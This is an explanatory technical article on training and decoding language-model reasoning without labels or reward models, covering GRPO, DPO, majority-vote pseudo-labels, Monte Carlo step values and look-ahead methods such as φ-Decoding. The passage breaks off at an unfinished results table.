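# Self-training of language model reasoning without labels or reward models: look-ahead, self-estimated step values and failure modes

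## What counts as self-training without labels or a reward model?

Self-training is a family of methods in which a machine-learning model learns from data it produced itself. In one round, a language model typically writes several solutions to a problem, a scoring rule ranks them, and an update to the model's parameters makes solutions like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring rule usually relies on something outside the model, such as an answer key. Because answer keys are expensive and many questions don't have one, researchers have tried to use less and less outside information. In the most extreme methods, the score comes from the model alone.

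### A language model as a policy

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a response, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through rewards, call any such rule for choosing actions a policy. They write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. It is a product of token probabilities, which for a page of working is a vanishingly small number, so in practice everyone uses its logarithm:

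$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean less likely text. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Extra tokens can't raise this sum, so long responses tend to score lower than short ones, and many methods divide by the number of tokens to correct for this.

Researchers can also split the same response into steps, each a sentence or a line of working. They choose where each step ends, and line breaks are a common choice.

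Sampling temperature controls how varied the responses are. The model computes a raw score $z_v$ for each token $v$ and draws $v$ with probability proportional to $\exp(z_v/T)$, where $T$ is the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at $T=1$, they have about 0.94 and 0.06 at $T=0.5$, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at $T=2$. Self-training needs several different attempts at one problem, so it samples at a temperature well above zero.

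Entropy, $H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$, measures how spread out a distribution is. With natural logarithms, an even split between two tokens has entropy 0.69, the 0.8/0.2 split has 0.50, and a guaranteed outcome has entropy 0. Entropy describes the whole distribution at one position, while log-probability describes only the token drawn. People often call both "confidence". *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns against reading either as a probability of being correct unless further evidence ties it to correctness.

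The last basic quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p_v \log(p_v/q_v)$, which compares two distributions. It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as $p$ puts weight where $q$ puts little. In training, $p$ is the current policy and $q$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before the update. The divergence then measures how far training has moved the model, and penalizing it limits that movement.

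### Two ways to learn from a score

The policy gradient is the older of the two standard recipes. It samples responses and shifts the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{A}(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat{A}$, the advantage, is how much better a response did than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, a negative one less likely.

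The baseline used to come from a second network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with a group average, in a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If one response in four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the rewarded response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and subtracts a KL penalty. Comparing responses to the same prompt controls for difficulty, since a reward of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard theorem and poor for easy arithmetic, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*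 (2026) notes. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes no gradient.

The other recipe, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs only pairs: two responses to one prompt, with one of them marked better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the aim of maximising a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy for that aim has a closed form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They then assume the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the better response $y_w$ beats the worse one $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The prompt term cancels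 in the subtraction, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_w - \beta \Delta_l)$$

Here $\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the better response relative to the reference model, and $\Delta_l$ is the corresponding difference for the worse response.

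Before training, the policy and reference assign the same probabilities, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of the better response from −40 to −38 and lowers that of the worse one from −42 to −45. The bracket becomes $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$ and the loss falls to 0.47. The loss depends only on the difference between these two changes. If the better response instead drops from −40 to −41 and the worse one from −42 to −48, the bracket is again 0.5, although both responses have become less likely. If the pair is labelled the wrong way round, the loss trains the model towards the worse solution.

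### Where the signal comes from

Neither recipe depends on where the reward or label comes from, but sources differ in how much outside knowledge they bring in. Complete human solutions, which the model learns to imitate, bring in the most. A reference answer specifies only the final result, not the reasoning. A reward model is a second network trained, usually on human comparisons, to score responses; a process reward model scores each step. Both can score new problems without new labels, but their scores still depend on the labels they were trained on. An outside checker, such as a compiler running tests, judges responses without using the language model. An intrinsic reward is computed only from the language model itself, using its probabilities, the agreement among its samples, or its own written verdicts.

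Papers define "unsupervised" differently. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any reward that needs no human labels, including rewards from compilers and proof checkers. It separates these external rewards from intrinsic ones. This distinction matters more than the name, because a compiler remains equally reliable throughout training, while an intrinsic reward changes along with the model it is training. In the paper's experiments, training on intrinsic rewards ended in collapse, with the reward high and accuracy falling.

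The survey by Yang and colleagues sorts methods by how much human input they continue to need. At level 0, every training problem comes with a human answer or judgement. At level 1, a reusable evaluator applies human standards to many responses. At level 2, the reward comes from model confidence, agreement, an available reference or an observable outcome. Two higher levels concern who designs the tasks. Four well-known methods show that the change from one level to the next is gradual.

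*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) prompted a 6-billion-parameter model with about ten worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for every problem in a dataset. It kept the rationales whose answer matched the reference answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. When the model failed a problem, STaR gave it the correct answer as a hint, had it write a rationale leading to that answer, and removed the hint from the training example. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, this reached 72.5%, against 73.0% for a model 30 times larger trained to answer directly. The model writes its own reasoning, but filtering it requires reference answers, which is equivalent to giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Genius* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which presents a label-free framework built on simulated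 continuations, lists STaR among the baselines that need only unlabelled prompts, which cannot be true of STaR in its original form.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had the model grade its own whole responses instead of checking them against an answer key. For each prompt, Llama 2 70B wrote four responses and scored each from 0 to 5 against a fixed list of criteria, averaging three gradings. The best and worst responses formed a pair for DPO. Over three iterations, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following test, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, but mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. The method also used human judgement at the start, when the first model was trained on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 sample gradings kept because they agreed with human rankings. The survey by Yang and colleagues therefore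 treats it as a boundary case.

**Self-consistency preference optimisation (ScPO).** *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) builds on the possibility that a model that judges its own mathematics badly may still reach the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. The model solves each problem $k$ times, and a solution's votes are the number of solutions, including itself, that share its final answer. A solution with the most votes and one with the fewest form a preference pair, provided the winner's vote count clears a threshold. The pair's weight in a DPO-style loss is the vote margin divided by $k$. If eight attempts split five, two and one among three answers, the weight is $(5-1)/8 = 0.5$.

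Two iterations of training raised Llama-3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 41.2% to 63.9%, close to the 64.3% reached with pairs built from the true answers. On the harder MATH set, accuracy rose 5.3 points from 14.5%. Although the training pairs were built without answers, the experiment still relied on them, because Prasad and colleagues used a labelled development set to pick the vote threshold and the best checkpoint.

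**Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL).** *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) turns the majority vote into a reward for GRPO. The model writes 64 responses to a question, and the most common final answer becomes a pseudo-label, which is used as the correct answer without being checked. Responses that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, and 32 of the 64 are used in the update. The vote is repeated as the model changes, so the pseudo-labels can improve during training, and accuracy can exceed that of the initial model's majority vote.

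The model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition, which shows how far a model can adapt to a known set of questions. However, the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME. In a separate check, training on one benchmark also raised accuracy on the others. Zuo and colleagues got similar curves from two other reinforcement learning algorithms. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the vote with an online form of DPO, and notes that the field lacks a formal account of when such pseudo-labels are reliable.

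### What "unsupervised" leaves in place

Even the strictest of these methods relies on existing models and data. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls its method "fully unsupervised" because it uses no reference answers, human reasoning traces or reward model. The method rewards a response according to the share of sampled responses that have the same meaning. Yet training starts from pretrained Qwen models and, for mathematics, uses 20,000 prompts that people had collected. For general reasoning, the researchers also discarded questions on which a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, wrote more than 4,096 tokens, so the larger model influenced which questions were used for training.

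Prompts are the easiest of these ingredients to remove. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter model a single prompt naming a topic, and the model wrote its own questions. It acted as both proposer and solver. The proposer earned a reward when the solver's answers neither all agreed nor all differed, and the solver earned a reward for matching the majority answer. Accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. For programming, they replaced the majority vote with unit tests written by the proposer, which adds an outside checker because the tests have to be run. These experiments, like those of Xu and colleagues, started from instruction-tuned models, which had already been trained to follow requests. "Unsupervised" therefore describes one stage of training, and how well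 that stage works depends on what the model learned in earlier stages.

### Why score steps

All four methods score each response as a whole. *DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO for outcome rewards gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a solution sets up and solves an equation correctly but misreads the question in its last line, training makes the correct algebra less likely along with the mistake. Training also reinforces a pointless detour if the solution happens to reach the right answer. This credit-assignment problem gets worse as solutions get longer.

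*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to locate the first error in failed solutions. More than 60% of first errors came after the fiftieth step, so in a typical failure, an outcome reward penalizes a long run of correct steps. On a curated set of Olympiad-level problems, over 80% of the groups contained no correct solution at the start of training, and outcome-based GRPO gets no signal from such groups. The method has the model compare its failed attempt with a reference solution, find the first wrong step and write a replacement.

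On 334 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, continuations from the original wrong step succeeded 0.07% of the time, compared with 1.56% from the replacement step made using the reference solution. When the model had to find and repair the error without the reference solution, the success rate was 0.17%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the outside information. The unaided model still did somewhat better than when it continued from its mistake, but a label-free method would have only this small improvement to build on.

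*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has the model identify the faulty step on its own, return to that point and sample several new continuations, so that differences in outcome reflect the decision made there. This beat standard GRPO across the models and benchmarks tested, but it uses verifiable rewards, where a check at the end distinguishes success from failure. Without such a check, a step score has to come from the model's own estimate of how promising an unfinished solution is. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) gets this estimate by asking the model to judge individual steps. Xu and colleagues have the model write ahead and measure the probability it assigns to its own continuation.

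## How can a model estimate the value of an unfinished solution?

A step value is an estimate of how promising a partial solution is after a given step. Ideally it would equal the probability that the policy, continuing from that point, reaches the correct answer. Let $s_t$ be the prompt together with the first $t$ steps, and let a finished solution earn a reward $R$ of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The probability of success is then the expected reward:

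$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s_t] = P(\text{correct} \mid s_t)$$

The advantage of the next step is $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. A step that raises the chance of success from 40% to 70% has an advantage of +0.3. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimated these advantages on competition mathematics and found that most steps barely change the chance of success. A good step value would identify the few steps that decide the outcome.

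The value of an unfinished solution depends on both its content and the model that continues it. A correct but unusual opening has a low value if the model can't finish from there, and would have a higher value if a stronger model continued it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, stresses that changing the continuation policy, the length limit or the checker changes the quantity being estimated. It also distinguishes a step's predictive value from its causal contribution and from its plausibility. A high value doesn't prove that a step is valid, since the model may correct a mistake later or reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

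### Estimating the value with an answer key

A program can estimate $V$, which the model doesn't output, by sampling. The state of a half-written solution is text, so the program can feed that text back to the model and have it continue as many times as needed. Each continuation is a rollout. The share of rollouts that end in the reference answer is a Monte Carlo (random-sampling) estimate of the probability of success.

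Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used this idea to label reasoning steps without human graders. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer $a^*$. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote $N = 8$ continuations from each step, ending in answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, and Wang and colleagues considered two labels:

$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

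The soft label estimates $V$, while the hard label only indicates whether success is possible and is more likely to mark a step as good as $N$ grows. If the model recovers from a wrong step 5% of the time, the hard label marks that step as good with probability $1 - 0.95^N$, which is 19% for four continuations, 34% for eight and 96% for 64.

Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps by hand. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard labels were 86% accurate. As they added more continuations, the hard labels became less accurate, while the soft labels moved closer to the human ones. They still used hard labels, which were simpler to train on, and found no substantial difference in the resulting process reward model. The model that wrote the continuations mattered more. Larger models gave better labels, and removing the evaluated questions from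 the model's training data made the labels much worse.

*VinePPO* applies the same estimate during reinforcement learning. At each step of a training solution, the policy writes $K$ rollouts $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_K$, usually nine, and the average reward is the step value:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

The difference between the value estimates before and after a step becomes the advantage of every token in that step. The policy doesn't train directly on the rollouts, which are used only to estimate values. They replace the value network, a second network that older policy-gradient methods train to predict the expected reward.

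A handful of rollouts gives a noisy estimate. If the true probability of success is $p$, the standard error with $n$ independent rollouts is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $n = 8$, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/8} = 0.18$. Three, four or five of the eight rollouts succeed 71% of the time, and the other 29% of the time the estimate is wrong by at least 0.25. An advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.25 when both values are near 0.5. A step that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 would therefore be very hard to detect. Reducing the standard error of a single value to 0.05 takes 100 rollouts.

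The estimates are less noisy when the outcome is nearly certain. At $p = 0.95$, eight rollouts give a standard error of 0.08. Consistent with this, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that errors shrank towards the end of a solution. They used averages over 256 rollouts as the true values, and between 70% and 90% of *VinePPO*'s estimates were within 0.05 of them. Nine rollouts can be this accurate only if most partial solutions are almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. At $p = 0.5$, the nearest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, which are both off by more than 0.05.

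Training can tolerate some of this noise. The estimated policy gradient is unbiased for any $K \geq 1$, so errors tend to cancel over many examples. Increasing $K$ from 1 to 3 to 9 still improved accuracy. Compared with using a value network, the rollouts made each training iteration up to twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for a 1.1-billion-parameter one, but *VinePPO* matched the best accuracy of the value-network approach in less total time. *TPPO* (2026) instead tries to improve the learned value function, which avoids the extra rollouts.

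### Replacing correctness with likelihood

Without a reference answer, rollouts can't be marked right or wrong, but a program can still measure the probability the model assigns to each one and how similar they are to one another. The Predictive Decoding method uses the probabilities to choose steps while a model answers a question.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, took the idea from model predictive control, a technique from industrial process control. A controller forecasts the results of possible plans, carries out the first action of the best plan, and then forecasts again from the new situation. If $J$ measures how good a complete sequence of actions is, the choice at time $t$ is

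$$a'_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\Big[\max_{a_{t+1}, \dots, a_T} J(a'_{<t}, a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_T)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the value of the best outcome reachable after each candidate action. Ordinary greedy generation has no such term, because it selects whatever is most probable given the text so far. When a model has no outside feedback, Ma and colleagues use the model's own probability of the sequence in place of $J$.

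They call the cost of short-sighted generation the myopic gap. It is the difference between the probability of the most probable complete solution and that of the solution $a'$ that greedy generation finds:

$$p^* = \max_{a} P(a_0, \dots, a_T) - P(a'_0, \dots, a'_T)$$

Suppose opening X has probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, while opening Y has probability 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy generation picks X and ends with a solution of probability 0.30, although the solution through Y has probability 0.36.

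Nobody can search every possible solution, so Ma and colleagues compared greedy generation with their own method and with beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts in parallel. Any more probable solution they found gives a minimum size for the gap. For Llama-3 8B, the gap exceeded 0.01 on 63% of GSM8K problems and 59% of MATH problems. On GSM8K, it exceeded 0.01 for 76.5% of wrong answers and 57.3% of correct ones. Greedy generation therefore often misses a more probable solution, even when it answers correctly. But the gap measures only probability, and the more probable solution may be the wrong one.

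To reduce the gap, Predictive Decoding repeats a short procedure at every step. The model writes $K$ rollouts, each consisting of a candidate step and up to $T_0$ further steps. If rollout $k$ has probability $P_k$, its weight is $w_k = \exp(P_k/\tau)$. The program draws one rollout with probability proportional to its weight, keeps the first step, and starts again from there. In the limit of many rollouts, this amounts to choosing the step $a_t$ with probability

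$$p_\tau(a_t) \propto \pi(a_t \mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[P(a_t, a_{>t} \mid s)\big]/\tau\Big)$$

where $s$ is the text so far and $a_{>t}$ the simulated future. A small $\tau$ strongly favours steps with probable futures, while a large one brings back ordinary sampling. To save computation, the program also keeps old rollouts in a pool and reuses any whose opening matches the steps taken since.

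The formula barely favors likelier rollouts when the rollouts are long. For example, two 60-token rollouts with average log-probabilities of −0.3 and −0.5 per token have total probabilities of about $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-13}$. Dividing either by any ordinary $\tau$ gives nearly zero, so both weights are nearly 1. Averaging the log-probabilities, as later methods do, avoids this problem.

### What exact look-ahead would compute

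A result about sampling makes clearer what a likelihood score rewards. One way to sharpen a model is to raise the probability of every complete response to a power $\alpha > 1$ and rescale, which makes the likeliest responses likelier still. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derived the exact rule for choosing the next token $x_t$ under this power distribution:

$$p_{\text{pow}}(x_t \mid s) \propto p(x_t \mid s)^\alpha\, \zeta(x_t), \qquad \zeta(x_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future} \sim p}\big[p(\text{future} \mid s, x_t)^{\alpha - 1}\big]$$

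Sampling at a low temperature, $T = 1/\alpha$, produces only the first factor, so look-ahead has to add the factor $\zeta$. For $\alpha = 2$, $\zeta$ is the expected probability of a sampled future, which is close to the quantity inside the exponential in Predictive Decoding.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains that the look-ahead factor makes power sampling favour tokens with a few likely futures, whereas low-temperature sampling favours tokens with many unlikely ones. Suppose token A has probability 0.4 and only one possible continuation, while token B has probability 0.6 and six equally likely continuations. With $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 0.36, so it chooses A 31% of the time. Power sampling multiplies these weights by the look-ahead factor, which is 1 for A and 1/6 for B. This reduces B's weight to 0.06 and raises A's share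 to 73%.

Likelihood look-ahead favours A because its continuation is more predictable. That is useful if A leads cleanly to the answer and B leads to confusion. But the calculation would be the same if A were a mistake that the model always follows up in the same way and B had six valid ways to finish. The method therefore helps only to the extent that predictable continuations are correct.

Ji and colleagues estimate $\zeta$ by sampling $M$ futures for each candidate token. Each estimate is unbiased, but turning the estimates into probabilities means dividing by their weighted sum, which introduces a bias proportional to $1/M$. They reduce this bias to the order of $1/M^2$ with the jackknife, a correction that recomputes the result with each sample left out in turn.

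Other methods aim for the same sharpened distribution with less simulation. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds*, maintain a population of partial solutions and use estimated futures only when choosing which ones to keep. *Power-SMC* (2026) simulates no futures and reweights and resamples partial solutions as they grow.

### Adding agreement: φ-Decoding

A model can be very confident in a wrong step, and a likelihood score then reinforces the error. As a check, *φ-Decoding* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also measures agreement among the simulated futures. The method, on which the same group's Genius builds, keeps $M$ partial solutions in parallel, and the policy proposes $N$ next steps for each. Most of the experiments used $M = N = 4$, which gives 16 candidates.

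The policy then writes one simulated future for each remaining candidate. The foresight score is the average log-probability of that future's $L$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$:

$$F_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, a_{\leq t}, y_{<i})$$

A score near zero means that the model's own continuation is very predictable to it. The candidate's advantage is the change in foresight score from the previous step, $A_t = F_t - F_{t-1}$.

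For agreement, a clustering program sorts the futures into three groups. A candidate's alignment score $C_t$ is the share of all the futures that fall in the same group as its own. The total score normalises each part across the candidates and adds the two:

$$R = \frac{\exp(A_t/\tau_1)}{\sum \exp(A_t/\tau_1)} + \frac{\exp(C_t/\tau_2)}{\sum \exp(C_t/\tau_2)}$$

with $\tau_1 = \tau_2 = 0.6$. The program draws the next $M$ partial solutions from the candidates, without replacement and with weights $\exp(R/\tau)$.

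Subtracting $F_{t-1}$ changes how candidates rank only when they extend different partial solutions. Candidates that extend the same partial solution share the same $F_{t-1}$, which cancels when the formula normalises them, so their ranking depends only on $F_t$. When the partial solutions differ, the subtraction favours a step that improved a weak solution over one that left a strong solution unchanged.

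The agreement measure is also weaker than a vote on answers. The default clustering method, TF-IDF, represents each text by its words and gives more weight to the distinctive ones, so it can group two futures together because their wording is similar, even if their answers differ in one digit. The futures also all come from the same model, so they can share a misconception.

Two pruning rules reduce the computation:

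- **Width:** before simulating any futures, the program computes each candidate step's own probability. It removes candidates that fall more than one standard deviation below the mean.
- **Depth:** once the largest cluster holds at least 70% of the futures, look-ahead stops and the model finishes its solutions in the ordinary way. Xu and colleagues also set a minimum and maximum number of look-ahead steps, often four and eight.

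The depth rule ends the search once there is agreement, on the assumption that the hard decisions have been made. If that agreement comes early and is mistaken, the search stops before the model can find another approach.

### Rules from martingale theory

In *Martingale Foresight Sampling*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) criticise φ-Decoding for relying on rules of thumb and derive replacements from martingale theory. A martingale is a sequence of random quantities, like a player's money in a fair game, in which the expected next value, given everything known so far, equals the current one. In a submartingale, the expected next value is at least as high as the current one. Li and colleagues treat the foresight score like the player's money and look for solutions on which it is expected to rise fastest.

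Their scoring rule comes from the Doob decomposition, a theorem that splits any such sequence into a predictable trend and unpredictable fluctuations around it. The value of a step is its contribution to the trend:

$$V_{\text{MFS}}(a_t) = \mathbb{E}[F_t - F_{t-1} \mid \text{history}, a_t]$$

The method estimates this expectation by averaging over several simulated futures. The expression inside the expectation is the same as φ-Decoding's advantage. In practice, the scoring drops the cluster term, and averaging reduces the noise from relying on a single future.

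The pruning rule is new as well. It compares each partial solution $i$ with the best one and removes it if it has fallen too far behind:

$$F_t^{\text{best}} - F_t^{i} \;\geq\; \mu_F + \lambda_1 \sigma_F$$

Here $\mu_F$ and $\sigma_F$ are the mean and standard deviation of the current scores. The formula works only with positive scores, such as probabilities. With average log-probabilities, which are negative, the right-hand side can fall below zero, and the rule would then remove even the best solution. The paper's appendix also states that a larger $\lambda_1$ prunes more aggressively, but in the formula it makes removal harder.

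Look-ahead stops when no candidate has an expected gain above $10^{-6}$. Li and colleagues justify this with the martingale convergence theorem, under which a suitably bounded submartingale converges to a finite limit. The theorem guarantees that a limit exists, but it doesn't show that the process has reached it after one step without a gain, or that the limit corresponds to a correct answer. After look-ahead stops, the model completes the surviving solutions and a majority vote selects the answer, so the method still uses agreement between solutions to choose the final answer, though not to score steps.

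The theory fits the true step value better than the foresight score. If the policy samples its next step in the usual way, the current chance of success equals the average of the chances after each possible step. True values therefore form a martingale, and choosing better-than-average steps raises them. Foresight scores need not form a martingale, because each step changes which text the model simulates. The score can rise merely because the remaining text is more routine.

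Li and colleagues' own check also fits the theory poorly. On ReClor, a logical reading test, the average advantage was higher on correct paths (−0.458) than on incorrect ones (−1.027), but a submartingale would need an average of at least zero. The experiments can still support the method as a practical procedure, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on how well the base model's foresight scores are calibrated.

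### One decision worked by hand

This invented example shows how likelihood and agreement can lead to different choices. A shop takes 25% off an £80 coat and then adds 10% tax to the reduced price, so the correct final price is $80 \times 0.75 \times 1.10 = £66$. The policy proposes three first steps and writes one future for each. Every future has four tokens to keep the arithmetic short.

| Candidate step | Simulated future | Token log-probabilities | Average $F_t$ | Share with same answer |
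|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| A: "25% off and 10% on is a net 15% off." | Takes 15% off £80 and gets £68 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.2, −0.1 | −0.125 | 1/3 |
| B: "The reduced price is £60." | Adds £6 tax and gets £66 | −0.3, −0.5, −0.2, −0.4 | −0.350 | 2/3 |
| C: "The full price with tax is £88." | Takes 25% off £88 and gets £66 | −0.6, −0.3, −0.5, −0.6 | −0.500 | 2/3 |

A is wrong because the two percentages apply to different amounts. But it is a familiar shortcut that the model continues fluently, so its future has the highest likelihood. The total probabilities of the futures for A, B and C are $e^{-0.5} = 0.61$, $e^{-1.4} = 0.25$ and $e^{-2.0} = 0.14$. If the candidate steps are equally probable and these figures are used as $P_k$, Predictive Decoding with $\tau = 0.1$ chooses A about 97% of the time. Martingale Foresight Sampling also ranks A first. If the previous foresight score was −0.40, the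 estimated gains are +0.275 for A, +0.05 for B and −0.10 for C.

Agreement favours B and C, because two of the three futures end in £66. With the answer key, the Monte Carlo estimate from these single rollouts would also be 1 for B and C and 0 for A.

φ-Decoding combines the two signals. Grouping the futures by answer for simplicity, its normalised advantages are 0.45, 0.31 and 0.24, and its normalised alignment scores are 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39. The totals are 0.67 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.63 for C, so B narrowly wins. These totals only tilt the draw. With $\tau = 1$, a single draw selects A, B and C with probabilities of about 34%, 34% and 32%, and the method relies on keeping several partial solutions alive.

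If the policy had proposed a reworded version of the shortcut instead of C, two of the three futures would have ended in £68, and agreement would have favoured the same mistake as likelihood did.

### The cost compared with tree search

Look-ahead multiplies the amount of text a model generates. If a solution has ten steps of 30 tokens each and the model simulates 16 candidates to the end at every step, it generates 26,400 tokens to produce a 300-token answer, or 88 times as many. Shorter look-ahead and pruning reduce the total.

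Tree search can revisit earlier decisions as well as look ahead. Tree-of-Thoughts builds a tree of partial solutions and has the model evaluate the branches. Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly walks down such a tree, extends it, and uses the results to update the values of earlier steps. With $b$ options at each of $T$ steps, a full tree has $b^T$ endings, so practical searches explore only a small part of it. Foresight methods choose each step only once, so the number of decisions grows linearly with the length of the solution.

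Xu et al. and Li et al. both report average computation over the same six reasoning benchmarks. The table shows their figures as multiples of the computation used by ordinary step-by-step generation.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary generation | 1 | 1 |
| Tree-of-Thoughts | 52 | 62 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 134 | 115 |
| Predictive Decoding | 51 | 58 |
| φ-Decoding | 48 | 44 |
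| Martingale Foresight Sampling | 33 | 35 |

The foresight methods use much less computation than Monte Carlo tree search. The difference is smaller when they are compared with Tree-of-Thoughts, and on Llama it almost disappears for Predictive Decoding and φ-Decoding. Ma and colleagues also found that Predictive Decoding needed about half the computation of Monte Carlo tree search when both used *Math-Shepherd*'s process reward model to score steps.

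φ-Decoding uses most of its computation to simulate futures. On Llama, removing these simulations cut computation by 80%, while removing the pruning rules raised it by 24%. Martingale Foresight Sampling keeps eight partial solutions with eight rollouts each, compared with φ-Decoding's four and four, so its lower total computation must come from stopping and pruning earlier. Switching off its stopping rule raised computation on Llama by 58%.

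These figures estimate computation from the number of tokens generated and the size of the model. They leave out the computation for processing the partial solution before each rollout, and they don't measure waiting time, which can be much shorter when a machine runs many rollouts in parallel. The baseline figures in the two papers are identical, which suggests that Li and colleagues reused the earlier results instead of rerunning every method on their own hardware.

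A decoder has to do this extra computation for every question. If a training method does it while preparing its data instead, the trained model can then answer with the usual amount of computation.

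## How well do these estimates track correct reasoning?

A step score is useful for choosing steps or training on them only if good steps tend to score higher than bad ones. The most direct check is to have people judge the same steps. Ma and colleagues ran two such tests in the paper that introduced Predictive Decoding, and look-ahead clearly helped in only one.

### Comparison with human judgements

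The first test used AlfWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks by typing commands. GPT-3.5 Turbo was prompted to rate unfinished attempts, and human annotators rated each step from 0 (the agent is unlikely to complete the task) to 1 (it is likely to). The second test used GSM8K and scored each partial solution by the probability Llama 3 8B gave it, while human annotators marked each step as correct or incorrect. Only the GSM8K test examines likelihood, which foresight scores are based on.

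Ma and colleagues reported two measures. Correlation, $\rho$, shows whether higher scores go with better human ratings: it is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none. Expected calibration error (ECE) shows whether the scores work as probabilities. The calculation sorts $n$ scores into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its steps that are correct:

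$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{average score}(B_m)\big|$$

If steps with scores around 0.9 are correct 60% of the time, the calibration gap for that bin is 0.3. Calibration error and correlation can disagree. If 60% of steps are correct and a model gives every step a score of 0.6, the calibration error is zero, but the scores don't distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. Correlation therefore matters more for choosing between steps.

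| Test | Look-ahead | Correlation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
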